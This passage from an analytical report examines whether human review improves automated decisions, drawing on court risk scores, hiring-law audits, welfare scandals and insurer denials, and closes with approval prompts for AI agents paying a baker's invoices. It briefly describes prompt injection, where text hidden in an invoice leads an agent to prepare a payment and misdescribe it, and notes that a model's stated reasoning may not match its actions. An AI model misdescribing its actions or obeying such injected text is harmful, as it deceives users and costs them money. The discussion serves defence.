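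**Training and warnings.** The trial of physicians suggests that people can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of general instruction on AI. Specific warnings may do more. In an experiment on selecting job applicants, decision-makers checked the information more thoroughly if researchers had told them about possible system errors. However, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that warnings that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" fail. People may stop noticing a general reminder, as they do with cookie banners. The EU AI Act requires that systems help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Such a reminder would easily meet that requirement, but it might achieve very little.

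Practice with feedback can make people's predictions worse. In the follow-up on risk scores, some participants learned after each prediction whether the defendant had broken the release conditions or the borrower had defaulted. Their guesses moved closer to 0% or 100%, and they did worse than people who saw only the score. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 30% risk was a good estimate. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which could avoid this problem if the data covered many cases.

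Reviewers may also lose skills they learned in training. Experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the fall. If the effect is real, a reviewer who passes a test on the first day may fail it a year later.

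**Accountability.** In the experiment on job applicants, reminding decision-makers of their responsibility didn't lead them to check more thoroughly, so telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students in a simulated cockpit made fewer errors caused by automation if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance than if they were accountable for other things.

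Signing a dismissal makes the warehouse manager nominally responsible for it. To hold the manager accountable for accuracy, the employer would have to find out later which dismissals were wrong and whether the manager could have known. SB 947's burden of proof encourages employers to keep records, but a record that a review was completed doesn't show whether the reviewer was right.

### Where review is likely to help

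Who chooses the cases for review matters as much as who reviews them. Suppose a company's software is wrong in 2% of all decisions but in 30% of the decisions that people contest, because many of those people already know about a specific mistake. The reviewer from the first example would slightly raise the error rate by checking every decision, but would cut the error rate among contested decisions from 30% to 18.7%.

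When software is usually accurate and people know enough to recognise its mistakes, this is an argument for review on request, as in Colorado and under the GDPR. But review on request doesn't help people who are too busy or frightened to ask, and it can't undo an irreversible payment.

Reviewing every case makes more sense when the system is often wrong, when reviewers have relevant information that it lacks, or when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. A judge at a bail hearing may meet the second condition, and the baker meets the third. A loan officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing the same data that an accurate scoring system used meets none of them. Requiring that officer's approval might still serve dignity or accountability, but the experiments give little reason to expect fewer wrongful refusals.

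## Records and inquiries from systems in use

Records from real deployments cover decisions about actual jobs, benefits and prison terms, and reviewers who answer to employers or voters. Researchers can also use them to check whether companies obey a disclosure duty. But the records rarely contain the right answer to each case, which researchers usually know in experiments.

### New York City's missing notices

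New York City has enforced a disclosure law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or assess employees for promotion. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the software favours people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary of the results online. The employer must also notify candidates before using the software on them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the software assesses and tell candidates they can request a different process. The city's rules don't require the employer to grant that request, so the law hardly requires consent.

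Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audits posted by 18 of 391 employers (4.6%) and notices posted by 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight owes candidates no notice. Candidates can't see the weights, so they can't tell this employer from one that uses no software or one that breaks the law.

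The students' counts are therefore consistent with almost any rate of compliance. The rate for the notice duty was 100% if the 13 employers with notices were the only ones using covered software, and about 7% if half of the 391 employers used it.

Employers also have little reason to decide that the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require an employer to act on a disparity that its audit finds. But once the employer posts the audit, a rejected applicant can cite the figures in a discrimination lawsuit. An employer unsure whether the law applies can avoid this risk by concluding that its managers' judgment counts for at least as much as the score.

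In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. It covered the first two years and found the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

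The 17 problems are better evidence of non-compliance than the missing notices, because companies that post an audit have in effect accepted that the law covers them. But the audit didn't establish how many of the companies that published nothing were breaking the law. In a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the Comptroller's office says the city had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, and that applicants often don't know about it. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain.

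Even the notices that exist may be of little help. *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the students' study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices.

The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and having employers demonstrate their software where appropriate. Neither change would help the city identify an employer that nobody complains about. A simple remedy would be to require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the output. Failing to declare would then itself be a violation, whether or not the employer thought the law covered its software.

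### What an override rate can show

The *override rate* is the share of AI outputs that a human reviewer changes or rejects. It is easy to count, and a very low rate looks like rubber-stamping. But the rate combines two things that an observer usually can't separate, namely corrected mistakes and spoiled correct outputs. As before, *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils:

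**override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f**

The same override rate can go with excellent or terrible decisions, as these invented cases show:

| System's error rate | What the reviewer does | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Corrects every error and spoils nothing | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | Corrects one error in 30 and spoils nothing | 1% | 29% |
| 20% | Corrects every error and spoils nothing | 20% | 0% |
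| 10% | Changes one output in five at random | 20% | 26% |

To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong. The formula also assumes that the reviewer and the system have the same goal, but judges often have a different one.

### Judges and risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. The score recommended low-risk offenders for alternatives to jail or prison, but judges made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave these alternatives to fewer than half of the people recommended for them.

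Reviewers can be influenced by a score even when they override more than half of its recommendations, as these judges did. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Many of the overrides also had little to do with predicting crime. Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated them as risky, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the score, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. This leniency accounts for a large number of overrides, many of which may have been right by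 the traditional aims of sentencing.

The same discretion also allowed less defensible preferences. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to matter most. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. A count of overrides wouldn't have distinguished leniency based on youth from leniency based on race.

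In 2011, Kentucky tried to make judges take its score more seriously with a law that recommended release without cash bail for defendants scored as low or moderate risk. On the scale, reproduced in an article from the Minneapolis Fed, up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could still demand cash bail, but according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, in the Kentucky Law Journal, they had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation.

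Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without recommendations to separate their effect from that of the risk information. A defendant with 13 risk points is hardly safer than one with 14, but only the first came with a recommendation for leniency. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that they reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes, because a judge could point out that the official tool recommended release if a released defendant committed a crime. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation for this protection, rather than because they are persuaded or inattentive.

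The Intercept (2020) reports a study by Megan Stevenson, which found that more than half of the law's initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, as judges returned to their old habits. They faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. The article also describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. An average override rate for the whole period would not have shown either the change over time or the racial disparity.

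The best evidence on whether overrides improve decisions comes from a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. Judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

A judge might override many detention recommendations just because she wants to release more people than the tool's designers did. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, removed this difference by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested again with how many of the 80 lowest scorers would have done so. Some of the lowest scorers had stayed in jail, so they estimated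 those defendants' outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released. This was possible because defendants came before judges more or less at random.

On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

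The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

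This matters for Colorado's rules, which treat a decision that contradicts the software as evidence that the decision-maker was independent. It may well be, but on these records the contradiction doesn't show whether the decision was good. Angelova and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires.

The result seems to conflict with the Wisconsin trial described earlier, in which a judge did better than the risk assessment. The Wisconsin data came from one judge, who may have resembled the skilled 10%, and the two studies used different tools and measures. The mid-Atlantic study also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done, and it counted arrests, which depend partly on where police look. Still, its results held up under several definitions of misconduct. The law there also allowed judges to consider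 only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison with an algorithm fairer than it would be in sentencing.

Override rates also change when reviewers have something to lose. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. A temporary fall in override rates may therefore reflect pressure on reviewers rather than a more accurate algorithm.

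### Polish job centres

Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Job-centre staff interviewed each person, and software used 24 pieces of information to calculate a score that placed the person in one of three groups. The second group could apply for the widest range of help. The third group, about 30% of the unemployed, included many people with disabilities, chronic illness or addictions, and in practice received very little help.

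Staff could change the group, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Later research put the share below 4%. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. They had to justify a decision only if they disagreed with the software.

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it instead.

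Staff could easily influence the result during the interview. For instance, they had to match each person's account of the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options, so an employee who thought someone belonged in the second group could choose answers that put the person there. The software then recorded an accepted recommendation, although the employee had in effect made the decision. The low override rate therefore understates staff influence, and the workarounds left no record that an unemployed person could examine or an auditor could count.

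A low rate also could not show that the software was accurate, because there was no right answer to compare its results with. The ministry had set the scoring to put about 60% of people in the second group and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% for the second group and 15% for each of the others, expecting this to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. These proportions reflected the money available and the ministry's priorities, and nobody had tested whether the groups matched what people needed. Even a conscientious employee who checked that the software had the right data could not check whether it had put the person in the right group.

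People in the third group had no right to learn how the software had classified them or to demand human intervention. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, had to go to court to obtain the scoring rules. The state's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on a narrower point, that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the system used. The government abolished profiling the following year. Most of the pressure to end it came from campaigners, auditors and judges, who could look at the system as a whole, and little came from the human with the final say.

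### Health insurers' denials

Unlike the courts and job centres, American health insurers keep records of how long reviewers spend on a case and what happens when patients appeal.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a Cigna system that checked whether a test or treatment was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for refusal and passed it to a company doctor. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

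A very short review time can show that nobody examined a case, which an override rate can't. Nobody can open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so most of these refusals must have gone through without a medical examination of the case, even if every one was correct under the patient's policy. A long review time doesn't show that a doctor examined the case, because a file can be open without anyone reading it. The Cigna system used simple matching rather than AI in the modern sense. California's later law on insurance denials reserves decisions about medical necessity for clinicians who consider the patient's own circumstances, so it would make such batch approval unlawful for those decisions.

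Appeals seem to be better evidence of mistakes because somebody examines the case again. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, analysed requests for advance approval of care in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older people. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

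About 9.6% of all refusals were reversed on appeal (0.117 × 0.817). If every refusal had been appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 9.6%, if none of the other patients had won, to almost 98%, if all of them had. The success rate among actual appeals, about four in five, can't be applied to all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a persistent doctor or a lot at stake. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, since the appeal may have included a document that was missing before.

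A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 such refusals by large insurers from one week in 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. The year and the standard differ from KFF's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 13% is a far more plausible estimate of the share of wrongful refusals than 82%. Even at that rate, 3.2 million refusals a year would include more than 400,000 wrongful ones.

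The same caution applies to a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. The families who brought it allege that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, is wrong 90% of the time. They base this on the share of refusals reversed on appeal, but they say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for staff and families. The reversal rate can't settle that dispute because it doesn't show how staff used the estimate. KFF's figures also don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

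The appeals do show that few people get a review when they have to ask for it, even when most who ask win. Patients recovering from a stroke may be too ill to fight an insurer, and some will have gone without care or paid for it themselves. An insurer that expects nearly nine in ten patients not to appeal has little financial reason to be more careful about refusing care.

### Robodebt: removing the human check

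Governments usually set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries can show how a failure happened but not how often similar systems fail. The two best-known inquiries into automated welfare concern one scheme that removed human checks and one that kept them. They show that either arrangement can fail, but two cases are too few to show which is more dangerous.

Australia's welfare agency had long checked the income that benefit recipients reported against their tax records. When the figures didn't match, an employee investigated and could ask the employer for payslips before claiming any money back. Staff could handle about 20,000 cases a year this way. In 2015 the government introduced the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which it expanded in 2016. The scheme largely automated this work, and the agency was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week.

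The system divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. It then treated her as having concealed A$13,000 and calculated a debt. To avoid paying, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

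The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this would be unlawful without a change in legislation, but the scheme went ahead. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

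An employee who asked for payslips would have caught the woman's case immediately, so removing that step did damage. But the protection came from the request for evidence, and an employee who only confirmed the averages would have approved the same debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer with the expertise to notice the problem, warned senior managers in 2017 that the agency was claiming money people didn't owe, but she had no authority to stop it.

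Compensation came late and in stages. The government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, but later admitted that the debts had no proper legal basis. In 2020 it agreed to refund what it had collected and drop the rest. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million for about 394,000 people, an average of less than A$300 each before legal costs. Lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered more evidence about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

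Refunds don't compensate people for years of worry, and the first settlement covered little more than the delay. The amount increased only because of an inquiry with the power to demand internal documents, and few people harmed by a private company's software could expect such an inquiry.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: keeping the officials

In the Netherlands, officials were involved throughout the process. The tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, in many cases because of a missing signature or a small payment they couldn't document. It then demanded the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and some lost custody of their children.

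From 2013 the administration used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for examination. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

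Officials had little room to help even the parents they believed, because the administration interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs was entitled to nothing. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Parents therefore had a human decision, a human review and a human judge, but the same harsh rule applied at every stage. In 2017 the administration's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying that it had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors set the memo aside.

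In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blaming ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month. It is hard to say how much of the harm the model caused. Many parents came under suspicion because the administration investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency, which it could have done without a model. The model selected which parents officials reviewed, but the severity of the consequences depended on the repayment rule.

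The Dutch government pays every parent it recognises as a victim at least €30,000, however small the loss. It also cancels their public debts and pays off many of their private ones. It has recognised more than 40,000 parents, so the minimum payments alone come to over €1.2 billion. Their children receive between €2,000 and €10,000.

The fixed sum spares parents from proving a loss from ten years ago, and it is roughly 170 times the average payment from Australia's first settlement. But it is too low for a family that lost its house, and parents who want their full losses covered need a separate assessment, for which many have waited years. Taxpayers paid the compensation in both countries. None of it came from the people who designed the systems or from the departments' savings, so a duty to compensate may put less pressure on a public body than on a company.

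### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious recent case is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. No official findings have been published. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helps select targets, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

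*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

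These statements can all be true. If the database listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed the entry as designed, and a human could have approved the strike without a reason to doubt it. It is not publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, how long they had, or who ignored which warning. It is also unclear whether officers working without AI would have used the same outdated information.

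A pace of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself show that the review was inadequate, because many teams work at the same time and planners may have examined some targets weeks earlier. An investigator would need the log for this target, including the age of the imagery and any objections, to judge whether the review was meaningful. Until the Pentagon publishes a similar record, over-reliance on AI remains a plausible allegation by officials who may have their own reasons to blame the AI.

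Compensation can't repair this harm, and neither disclosure nor consent makes sense for the people under attack. Of the four conditions, only requiring a human to make the final decision could have protected the children, and only if that person had current information and time to use it.

### The moral crumple zone

After a failure like this, the human operator is often the easiest person to blame. In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what happened.

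One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early accounts blamed the operators for letting the reactor overheat. But a valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them unprepared and then returned control to them in a difficult situation.

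The idea builds on the earlier "liability sponge" and explains why a company might welcome a duty to keep a human in the process, but it doesn't describe every failure. In Australia and the Netherlands, the system's errors first harmed the people it assessed, who had to prove that they weren't cheats. The inquiries then placed much of the responsibility on ministers and senior officials rather than on the employees who had handled the files. They could do this because they had access to the memos; without such an investigation, the public sees only who signed the final decision.

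People can also shift blame to the machine. Kentucky's judges seem to have used lenient recommendations to protect themselves from blame. In Virginia, a low score may have similarly protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Judges there told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who commits another crime than for locking up someone who wouldn't have.

Reviewers are usually safer agreeing with the software than disagreeing. A Polish job-centre employee who changed the recommended group had to justify the change in writing and was solely responsible if it was wrong, whereas if she accepted a wrong recommendation, she could say the software had suggested it. Kentucky also required a reason only from judges who departed from the recommendation. A drafter could remove this imbalance by requiring a short reason for every decision. Some reviewers would paste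 in the same sentence each time, but an auditor could find the repeated sentences.

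## AI agents that ask before they act

The baker needs his AI agent to stop at the right moment and show him enough information to decide. He hardly needs a legal right to refuse, because he chose the agent and can switch it off, whereas the warehouse worker has no control over the software that assesses her for her employer.

Asking the user for approval protects other people much less than it protects the user. Suppose the agent drafts an email accusing the flour supplier of fraud, and the baker approves it. He has consented and a human has made the final decision, but the supplier bears the harm. The same problem arises when a user lets an agent delete a file that colleagues share or publish a customer's photograph.

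### The forged invoice, step by step

A baker's AI agent has read an emailed invoice for €4,800 and prepared a transfer. If it shows him only the supplier's name and the amount, he will probably approve, because he does owe the supplier for flour. A useful prompt would show the new account number beside the one he paid last month, with a warning that the new number comes only from this email and that he may not get the money back.

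Singapore's government gives similar advice in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), which is for organisations that use agents. It recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs or raw data.

The baker can't tell, even from a good prompt, whether the supplier has really changed banks. To find out, he has to phone the supplier, using the number on an older invoice. If the prompt arrives while he is taking bread out of the oven, he may tap "approve" without calling.

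The agent's request for approval can also mislead him. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page, warns of *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads, such as on a web page, manipulates what it does. Such text in an invoice could make the agent prepare a payment and also misdescribe it. Ordinary software should therefore check the payment's account number against the bakery's payment records. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers fixed controls over instructions to the model, and it warns that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately explain what it did.

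Approval should cover only the payment on the screen. European banks already have to link the authentication code for an online payment to a specific amount and payee, so the code fails if either changes. Once the baker approves, an instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds. If he refuses, the agent should leave the invoice unpaid and not look for another way to pay it. If he doesn't answer, it should also do nothing, although a genuine supplier may then have to wait.

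### Which actions need approval

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought and starts a refund request once the user approves.

The company's rules are strictest for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase, for instance with a fingerprint. Steele adds that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control. The service was first offered to US subscribers on an expensive plan. Ortiz (2026), in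 *Dots opens up*, reports that the company extended it to cheaper US subscriptions on 2 December.

A fingerprint check shows who approved a purchase, but not whether the seller is genuine. It would stop an agent from buying without permission, but a user who believes a forged bill could still approve the payment.

Users can often approve other actions in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that may let the user refuse an action, allow it once, allow low-risk actions from then on or, on some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* separates functions that only read data from those that create, update, delete, send or post it, and users can decide which functions need approval. When Anthropic's browser agent launched in August 2025, it asked the user before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal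 data.

| Product or guidance | What needs approval | Whether the user can approve in advance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase | No |
| Apps connected to ChatGPT | Depends on the action and the account | Yes, for low-risk actions and on some accounts for more |
| Anthropic's browser agent, at launch | Publishing, buying and sharing personal data | Partly, because its autonomous mode kept some checks for highly sensitive actions |
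| Mistral's agent | Whatever the user selects, with sending, posting and deleting in the higher-risk group | Yes, for each function |
| CodeBuddy, by default | Editing files, running commands and making network requests | Yes, though approval for editing files ends with the session |
| Singapore's framework | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Users may set their own limits, such as a sum above which the agent must ask |

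The companies differ more on whether an agent should ask before sending a message than before making a payment. But a message can be just as hard to take back, and IMDA lists sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data as examples of irreversible actions.

The rules rely on four main criteria, and none is enough alone:

- **Reversibility.** An agent can move a meeting back to its old time, but it can't make a customer forget an email. Some actions are reversible only for the user. The baker can cancel an order, for instance, after the supplier has already loaded the van.
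- **Amount.** A limit is easy to set and to check, but it doesn't cover harm without a price, such as a false accusation.
- **Effect on others.** The Singapore framework covers this only indirectly, through an agent's access to outside systems and through actions that "may trigger liability".
- **Sensitive data.** Even an agent that only reads files can cause harm if it later includes a customer's health details in a web search.

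Dayos, a software company in the framework's case studies, scored every type of request to its IT department on severity, reversibility and also whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos can sort requests this way because it knows what its IT department does, whereas the developer of a general-purpose agent has to guess what users will ask for.

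### Who bears a wrong payment

The baker's tap also affects who bears the loss, because under payment law that depends largely on whether the account holder authorised the payment. The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 if someone misused a lost or stolen card, and bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. Banks and business customers can agree to different terms on some of these points, though member states may protect very small firms as consumers.

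Lawmakers wrote these rules before AI agents could pay bills, so some of the following results are uncertain:

| What happened | Probable result in the EU |
|---|---|
| The baker approved the €4,800 transfer | He authorised it, although a fraudster deceived him, so he usually bears the loss |
| He approved all payments under €500 in advance, and the agent paid a forged invoice for €450 | He probably authorised it |
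| He set the same limit, but the agent paid €4,800 | The agent exceeded his instructions, but the bank may argue that he let it act for him |
| A criminal took control of the agent and paid without his approval | He didn't authorise it, but the bank may argue that giving the agent his credentials was grossly negligent |

The British reimbursement rule described earlier is more generous in the first case.

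Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before the transfer. This check could expose the forged invoice better than anything the agent can infer from the email, but only if the agent shows the baker the warning instead of dismissing it and paying the bill.

In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A transfer from a consumer's bank account generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Courts will have to decide how these rules about a "person" apply to software. The rules for consumers' bank accounts don't cover business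 accounts. A business usually bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

OpenAI says its Wallet keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes, which could help if a shop never delivers. But a user who confirmed the total with a fingerprint would struggle to claim that the purchase was unauthorised. The security check therefore protects users from an agent that acts alone, but makes them more responsible for what they approve.

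### How often people approve

The best figures on how often users approve an agent's requests come from programmers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. As with override rates, the figure alone doesn't show how carefully users checked each request.

Anthropic also studied how users' behaviour changes with experience in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

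Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people who no longer approve each step also have more reason to interrupt the agent later. The figures don't show that experience changed anyone's behaviour, because users who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it.

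It is also unclear whether this applies to the baker. A programmer can test the agent's code and restore an earlier version if it fails, but if the baker starts watching the agent instead of approving its actions, he may not notice the forged invoice until the money has gone.

Some users find the approval prompts pointless. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone who uses ChatGPT to update a project plan says they approve every request and asks for an option to allow such updates for 30 minutes at a time. The request is reasonable because a wrong date in a plan is easy to correct, though one complaint doesn't show how most people behave.

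### Approval fatigue and ways to ask less

*Approval fatigue* means that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Cookie banners seem to have trained many people to click "accept" in a similar way. An agent should therefore ask only when the answer is worth the interruption:

**chance of error × loss × share of errors the user catches > cost of the user's time**

In the earlier invented example, one in 1,000 of the baker's payments would go to a fraudster and lose him €2,000, and he catches 40% of these when the agent asks him. Asking about a payment so saves him €0.80 on average. If he spends 20 seconds answering and his time is worth €30 an hour, each prompt costs him about €0.17. If a misnamed file costs €5 to sort out and the other figures stay the same, asking about a file name saves only €0.002, which is less than the prompt costs.

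Unnecessary prompts also make the necessary ones less effective. If the agent makes ten payments a day and asks only about those, the baker's expected loss from fraud is €12 a day. If it also asks about 90 file changes, and he becomes so inattentive that he catches only 5% of the fraudulent payments, the expected loss rises to €19 a day.

Limiting what an agent can reach can reduce permission prompts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to chosen folders and network connections cut these prompts by 84% in internal use. The baker could similarly give his agent a copy of his price list but not the original, so that he wouldn't have to approve every edit.

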